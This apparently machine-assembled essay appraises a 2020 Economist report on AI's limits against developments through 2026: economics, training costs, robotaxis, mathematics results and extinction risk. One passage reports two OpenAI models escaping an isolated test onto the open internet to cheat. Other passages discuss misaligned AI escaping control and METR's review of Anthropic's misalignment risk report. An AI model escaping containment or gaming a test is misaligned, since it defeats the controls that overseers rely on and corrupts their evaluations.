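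In 2020 Cross had called AI "an artificial idiot savant" to explain why it would not replace lorry drivers. The 2023 report used "idiot savant" for the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003. Told to make as many paperclips as possible, it covers the Earth in factories and wipes out humanity on the way. Cross had treated AI's lack of common sense as a reason not to worry, but the 2023 report treated it as the source of the danger. The two uses are compatible, since a machine can lack the common sense needed to drive a lorry and still do damage if it is very capable in other ways. But it no longer followed, as it had in 2020, that AI was no threat because it lacked common sense.

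The same issue carried an essay by Ludwig Siegele, the European business editor, written in close collaboration with the briefings editor, Oliver Morton. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, the essay says that language models "have no sense of a world beyond the texts and images" they were trained on, which is almost the same diagnosis Cross had made. Siegele found it hard to imagine such models replacing humanity, but he still thought they were important, because "a technology need not be world-ending to be world-changing."

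### The superintelligence issue of July 2025

Two years later the paper took superintelligence as the premise of an editorial, *The economics of superintelligence* (2025). It wrote that AI's powers had "repeatedly and spectacularly outrun predictions". Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 18 years sooner than experts had forecast in 2021. The remark about predictions is perhaps the closest The Economist has come to admitting its own error, though it did not say whose predictions it meant.

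The leader set out what would happen if the technology bosses were nearly right. Employers would not pay a person more to do a task than the computing power to do it would cost, so cheap AI would hold down wages wherever it could do the work. Owners of AI-related capital would gain most, along with a few people whose skills complemented it. Interest rates might reach 20-30%. Epoch AI, a think-tank the paper called bullish, projected that the world economy would grow by more than 20% a year once AI could do 30% of tasks. World output is over $100trn, so that would add at least $20trn in one year. In 2020 Cross had found it implausible that AI would add $16trn by 2030.

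The Economist presented this as a thought experiment, and one of the issue's two briefings, *What if AI made the world’s economic growth explode?* (2025), discussed doubts about it at length. Automating all production would not be enough to make growth explode. According to a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, an economy of machines with fixed technology would settle at a steady rate of growth, determined by how much of its output it reinvested. Growth explodes only if AI also does the research, so that better machines invent better machines. Even then, the economist Tyler Cowen expected energy, regulation and "human stupidity" to slow growth. Daron Acemoglu of MIT thought AI would add no more than 1-2% to global GDP in total over a decade, but he had assumed, partly on the basis of research from 2023, that it could do only about 5% of tasks more cheaply than people.

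Investors seemed to side with the doubters. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest rates. But two economists at MIT found that bond yields had fallen on average around the release of new AI models. The Economist warned that investors might be underestimating AI's abilities as much as earlier forecasters had.

The other briefing was about safety. It covered the risks that terrorists would use AI to build biological weapons and that a "misaligned" AI, whose goals differ from its makers', would escape control. In its leader, the paper called these "tail risks" and complained that they had crowded out thought about the more probable effects. In a letter to subscribers, the paper's editor sounded more troubled and wrote of being "consistently struck by how privately nervous many of the AI pioneers are", even though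 none of them felt able to slow down. Whoever reached superintelligence first might gain a lead that nobody could close, so each company and country had a reason to put speed before safety. In 2023 the paper had used the difficulty of enforcing a pause as an argument against one, but now that difficulty was part of what alarmed its editor.

### Jobs, adoption and the boom

Meanwhile, the paper continued to doubt AI's commercial success. The world this wiki's *Artificial General Intelligence* is a language model's summary of a year of Economist articles, so its details need some caution. It reports that AI assisted 2% of American working hours in September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. In a forecasting exercise from November 2025, the median forecast among almost 350 experts and experienced forecasters was more than 18% by 2030. On average, they gave "powerful AI" a one-in-five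 chance of arriving by then.

In its issue of August 8th 2026, The Economist (2026) said governments were making "a dangerous bet on the AI boom" and asked whether America could retrain workers "before AI leaves them behind". The first headline concerns the risk that the boom will fail, and the second the risk that it will succeed too quickly for workers to adjust.

The issue of September 5th was similarly mixed. The Economist (2026) said in a leader that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, was powering the boom and that this was "Good". In the accompanying briefing, it asked whether Nvidia's financial support for its own customers would prove "a boon or a boondoggle". In other articles, it covered the risks facing firms that rent out AI computing power and asked whether anyone else would ever use AI as much as programmers did. Cross had raised much the same question about business in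 2020, when far less money depended on the answer.

### The warnings of 2026

The Economist's *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?* (2026), a leader published on July 23rd, expressed more anxiety about AI than any earlier leader discussed here. Its subheading, about AI, was "Not even its creators know how to keep up". Musk had told the paper that AI would exceed the thinking capacity of all humanity within five years, and that nobody could stop it. He proposed that the handful of leading developers in America and China vet each other's models, with governments stepping in against any that refused.

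The Economist thought his timetable was too fast, particularly for robots, but agreed with him about the direction. It said the most advanced models would "soon be able to think better than people" and that their abilities were doubling and redoubling. That week it had learned that two OpenAI models had escaped from a supposedly isolated test onto the open internet, which the paper said they did to cheat.

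The Economist objected to Musk's fatalism. He thought people would become powerless, yet he went on building the technology, accumulating wealth and arguing about wasteful bureaucrats. The paper called his plan for regulation "flimsy and self-serving", because it would leave humanity's future to a few men like him. If everyone believed that AI was unstoppable, Musk would be freer to build it without oversight. The paper had cited his commercial interests in 2023 as a reason to discount a call for caution, and in 2026 it cited them again as a reason to distrust a call to accept AI as inevitable.

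The paper's case for regulation had also changed. Three years earlier, its main grounds had been bias and privacy. "Artificial intelligence has not yet caused a calamity, but it might," it wrote in another 2026 opinion piece, *America should not imprison frontier AI*. It described models such as Anthropic's Mythos as extraordinarily good hackers, and recalled that America had created the Federal Reserve only after a financial panic. As the title shows, it did not want regulators to lock the best models away. When Anthropic delayed the public release of Mythos, the paper suggested in its summary of *Anthropic’s dangerous new AI model* that America's government might be losing out, as well as hackers.

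The Economist reopened the question of a pause on September 16th 2026 in *The end of the world is AI?*, an episode of its daily podcast that discussed whether AI was becoming uncontrollably powerful and whether a pause was feasible. In the title of a linked article, the paper argued that making AI safer was possible but that agreeing to do so might be impossible. On that week's cover, it asked whether anyone could stop the AI arms race, the blogger Mark reported in *Economist cover* (2026). In November the paper forecast that tension over AI would rise in 2027, according to RIA Novosti's *Economist спрогнозировал рост напряженности вокруг ИИ в следующем году* (2026).

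## Which of the 2020 judgements have held up?

Cross was most wrong about language and reasoning, the subjects on which he had sounded most certain. He was more accurate about how slowly firms and hospitals would change, and he was right that no AI winter was coming. His doubts about economic growth can't be settled until 2030, and six years without a disaster are only weak evidence about whether AI threatens human survival.

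### Language and reasoning

Cross thought that chatbots only appeared to understand language, and that this would limit their usefulness. He also wrote that machine-learning systems struggled with reasoning and with "generalising from the rules they discover". Mathematics is a good test of these claims, because a proof that merely looks right is useless.

On December 2nd 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains the question. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation maps some line into itself. This line, an invariant subspace, helps mathematicians break the transformation into simpler parts. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator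 on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space that matters most in mathematical physics, also has an invariant subspace (a closed one, other than zero and the whole space). In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read showed that the answer was no for a more general class of spaces. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes for Hilbert spaces, but withdrew it after a gap turned up within days.

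Claude proved that the answer is no for Hilbert spaces too. It built an operator as the limit of a sequence of simpler ones, assumed that the result had an invariant subspace and derived a contradiction. An internal research model found the argument on November 14th, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and worked with Claude on the wording. The website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-checkable version and ran it through three proof checkers, all of which accepted it. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) also confirms that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces and not some easier case.

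Claude had help, as a defender of Cross could point out. On November 5th it read a construction from an OpenAI result on a more modest problem. That construction kept the blocks of the operator apart, whereas Claude linked copies of the same block with small perturbations. But mathematicians borrow from each other in this way all the time. If Claude was pattern-matching, then pattern-matching is good enough for research mathematics, and calling a system a pattern-matcher no longer implies a low limit on what it can do.

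Cross mentioned the hope of Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google, that AI might speed up research by helping scientists keep up with the flood of papers. AI now also does some of the research. In November 2026 Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Euronews reported in *Claude resuelve la hipótesis de Riemann y revoluciona las matemáticas* (2026). Two months earlier it had met a challenge from Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, to do a very large calculation in a simplified theory of particles. Von Hippel explained in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) that he wanted a task physicists knew how to do in principle but that seemed out of reach in practice, because nobody can tell beforehand how hard a new idea will be to find. Claude completed the calculation within about a month.

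None of this settles whether Claude understands mathematics as a person does. But Cross predicted a ceiling on how useful chatbots would be, and it has not appeared. Many people evidently find them useful. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim in July 2026, when ChatGPT was less than four years old, that it had more than 1bn active users. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reported that by December ChatGPT had over 1.2bn weekly users, of whom more than 100m paid.

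### What is left of the brittleness

Cross's other complaint, that AI fails in odd ways on easy tasks, has held up better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

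The five best models answered 96-98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Part of that drop is to be expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are random, will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it probably makes AI look less reliable than it is in ordinary use. Even so, 86% is too low for work in which every mistake is expensive, such as processing payments without human checks.

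Most of the remaining weaknesses are in interpreting images. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the test, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. Cross's laboratory evidence had been mostly visual too: the stickers on the stop sign, the snow on the lane markings and the motorbike that a computer mistook for a parachute.

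In text-based tests, even questions designed to trick models no longer distinguish them well from people. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many of them tricks. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, though the sample is too small for the exact score to mean much. The test's website used to say that these people outscored every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but its owners have crossed that claim out. Cross was right that AI would stay unreliable in ways that surprise people, but wrong that this would keep it from doing hard intellectual work.

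### The cost of training

In a 2020 summary of Cross's article on computing, cristobalrn highlighted a training run that cost about $3m and computing power that doubled every three and a half months. That rate means about 3.4 doublings a year, or about 10.8-fold annual growth. At constant prices, the successor to a $3m run in 2020 would cost absurd sums, about $3.7bn in 2023 and $4.7trn in 2026.

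Cheaper chips would have made little difference. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimated that the price of computing falls tenfold every four to 12 years. At that rate, the cost of the largest runs would still grow at least sixfold a year. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended the same trend in computing power and found that one training run would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than America's GDP by June 2026. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the computing power that the trend predicted for the largest model of its day.

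The trend did break. Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months* quotes a finding that the computing power used to train notable systems has doubled roughly every six months since about 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated the cost of the final training run for 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. That cost grew about 3.1-fold a year across all the systems but only about 1.6-fold among the largest, though the estimates for single systems could be several times too high or too low. The table applies each rate to the $3m run.

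| Assumption | Growth per year | Cost in 2023 | Cost in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power doubles every 3.5 months, constant prices | 10.8-fold | $3.7bn | $4.7trn |
| Computing power doubles every six months, constant prices | 4-fold | $190m | $12bn |
| Epoch AI's cost trend, all systems | 3.1-fold | $89m | $2.6bn |
| Epoch AI's cost trend, largest systems | 1.6-fold | $12m | $48m |

Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100m. That is close to the figure for all systems and a small fraction of $3.7bn.

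More recent models have needed less computing power than many people assumed. GPT-3 took about 3 x 10^23 calculations. Jared Kaplan, one of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26. That is at most about 320 times as many as GPT-3, whereas the trend Cross cited implied a more than millionfold increase. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

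Cross was therefore right that training would become too expensive for most companies and universities. But progress did not depend on the growth rate he quoted, and investors were willing to pay far more than he seems to have expected. KPMG's forecast of an $80bn market for AI chips by 2025 was much too low. In November 2026 Xinhua reported that Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8bn, about 93% of it from data centres. That was roughly double the figure a year earlier, so in late 2025 Nvidia alone was selling $80bn-worth of products about every four months.

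### Driverless cars

Cross wrote that driverless cars "may never arrive at all". When his report came out, the few firms carrying passengers operated in small areas, mostly with a safety driver in the car. Four months later Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, and it has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Alphabet, its parent company, told investors in April 2025 that Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

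Cross's explanation for the delays has held up better than his forecast. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. A human driver who knew that somebody was under the car would have stayed put. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

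Waymo succeeded partly by making the problem easier. Its cars operate in areas that it has mapped in detail, use laser sensors and radar as well as cameras, and can get advice from remote staff when they meet a situation they can't handle. Rodney Brooks and Mary Cummings could fairly say that engineers take such measures when a machine lacks common sense. Still, passengers in several cities can order a driverless car, so even Cross's hedged "may never" was too pessimistic.

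### Jobs, firms and growth

Cross was right about radiologists. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American residency programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that the average radiologist earned $520,000. Mousa gave several reasons for the continued demand: models that beat doctors on standard tests do worse in real hospitals, regulators and insurers are wary of letting software work alone, and reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Cross had mentioned the first problem in his account of the pneumonia system.

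His general argument for not worrying about jobs, that machines lacked reasoning, has weakened. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Daron Acemoglu, a longtime sceptic of AI's economic effects, was one of them. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI’s Economic Reckoning*, that the past year's progress had surprised him, especially in coding. He thought AI would "definitely" be able to do 10% of jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. But he called it unrealistic to expect AI to do 40-50% of entry-level work within a couple of years, as Anthropic's boss, Dario Amodei, had suggested.

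Firms have adopted AI about as slowly as Cross expected, at least until recently. In 2023 The Economist cited official estimates that only 1.6% of American firms used machine learning in 2020. The Census Bureau, asking a somewhat different question, found that 9.7% of firms were using AI in August 2025. Individuals have adopted it faster. A Microsoft study covered in Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) found that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used a generative-AI tool in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) gives rates of 31.3% for America and 70.1% for the United Arab Emirates. The Microsoft figures include anyone who has used a tool, however little, so they are compatible with small effects on output.

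That makes PwC's forecast hard to judge. PwC expected AI to add $16trn to the world economy by 2030, which is at most 16% of current world output. Acemoglu's earlier estimate of 1-2% over a decade would be worth only about $1trn-2trn. At the latest quarterly rate, Nvidia sells about $460bn a year. Those sales show how much companies are willing to bet on AI, but the gains PwC forecast would have to come from what customers do with the chips. Cross called the forecast "implausible". That was too strong, given how much more capable AI has become, but he could still be right about the number if adoption is slow.

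Cross deserves credit for saying that another full AI winter was unlikely, which was not obvious in 2020. Svetlana Sicular of Gartner, a research firm, had told him that AI might be about to slide down the far side of the "hype cycle". A survey by O'Reilly Media, described in Fortune's *Why corporate use of A.I. flatlined in 2020* (2021), found that 26% of respondents had AI products that earned revenue, about the same as the year before. This lull was roughly the "autumnal breeze" Cross had forecast, but it didn't last, and the pandemic probably caused some of it. Cross expected existing uses of AI to prevent a winter, and they may have helped, but the later boom depended on the kind of progress he had doubted.

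### Human survival

No AI has come close to wiping out humanity, but that is only weak evidence that Cross was right to call such fears overblown. The people he dismissed as "doom-mongers" were mostly worried about machines much more capable than those of 2020 or even 2026, and a risk can be serious even if nothing happens for years. Suppose that in 2020 there was a 5% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the 80 years. The chance of surviving the first six would have been about 99.6%, compared with 100% if there was no danger at all. Surviving until 2026 therefore barely helps to tell the two cases apart, and it helps even less if most of the danger comes later.

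There are better arguments for Cross's view. People still control the electricity, chips and money that AI needs, and the best forecasters The Economist consulted in 2023 put the risk far below the experts' estimate. Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their makers didn't intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report in October and thought its judgement was probably correct.

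METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because it trusted Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Cross's reassurance also rested on what AI couldn't do. The extinction question is unresolved, but Cross's reason for dismissing it has largely gone because AI has gained many abilities since 2020.

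### "Without another breakthrough"

Most of Cross's verdicts applied only "without another breakthrough", and he never defined what would count as one. If scaling was a breakthrough, his forecast about language was never tested, because the condition was not met; if it wasn't, the forecast was wrong.

There is a reasonable case for counting large models as a breakthrough, as The Economist did in 2022. GPT-3 could take on new tasks from a prompt, an ability that many researchers had not expected size alone to produce. A discovery about what an old method can do may matter as much as a new method, as the late success of deep learning had already shown.

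One argument against Cross is that he seems to have meant new ideas, not scaling, when he wrote of a breakthrough. He contrasted it with more of the same, and the researchers he gave most space to wanted new ideas rather than scaling. Lohn and Musser wrote that the newest leading model usually involved no new concepts, only "a larger neural network and more powerful computing systems". The timing is also a problem. OpenAI had published GPT-3 two weeks before the report, so if that was the breakthrough, it had already happened and the report's account of AI's limits was already out of date. And if any big improvement can be called a breakthrough afterwards, no amount of progress could have proved Cross wrong.

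The second reading is more convincing for chatbots. The improvement from GPT-3 to the models of 2022 and 2023 came largely from more computing power and data, along with training on people's ratings of the answers, and it was enough to take chatbots past the limit Cross described. The mathematics of 2026 is harder to judge. Developers have since taught models to work through long chains of reasoning by rewarding correct answers, and Kaplan's emphasis on algorithms suggests that size was not the main cause of recent gains. Gary Marcus could add that a proof checker is a symbolic program, similar to the rules he wanted to combine with neural networks, although Claude found its argument in ordinary mathematical prose and the checkers only verified it. Someone who counts these methods together as a breakthrough can still say that Cross's condition was eventually met, but chatbots had already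 passed that limit by then.
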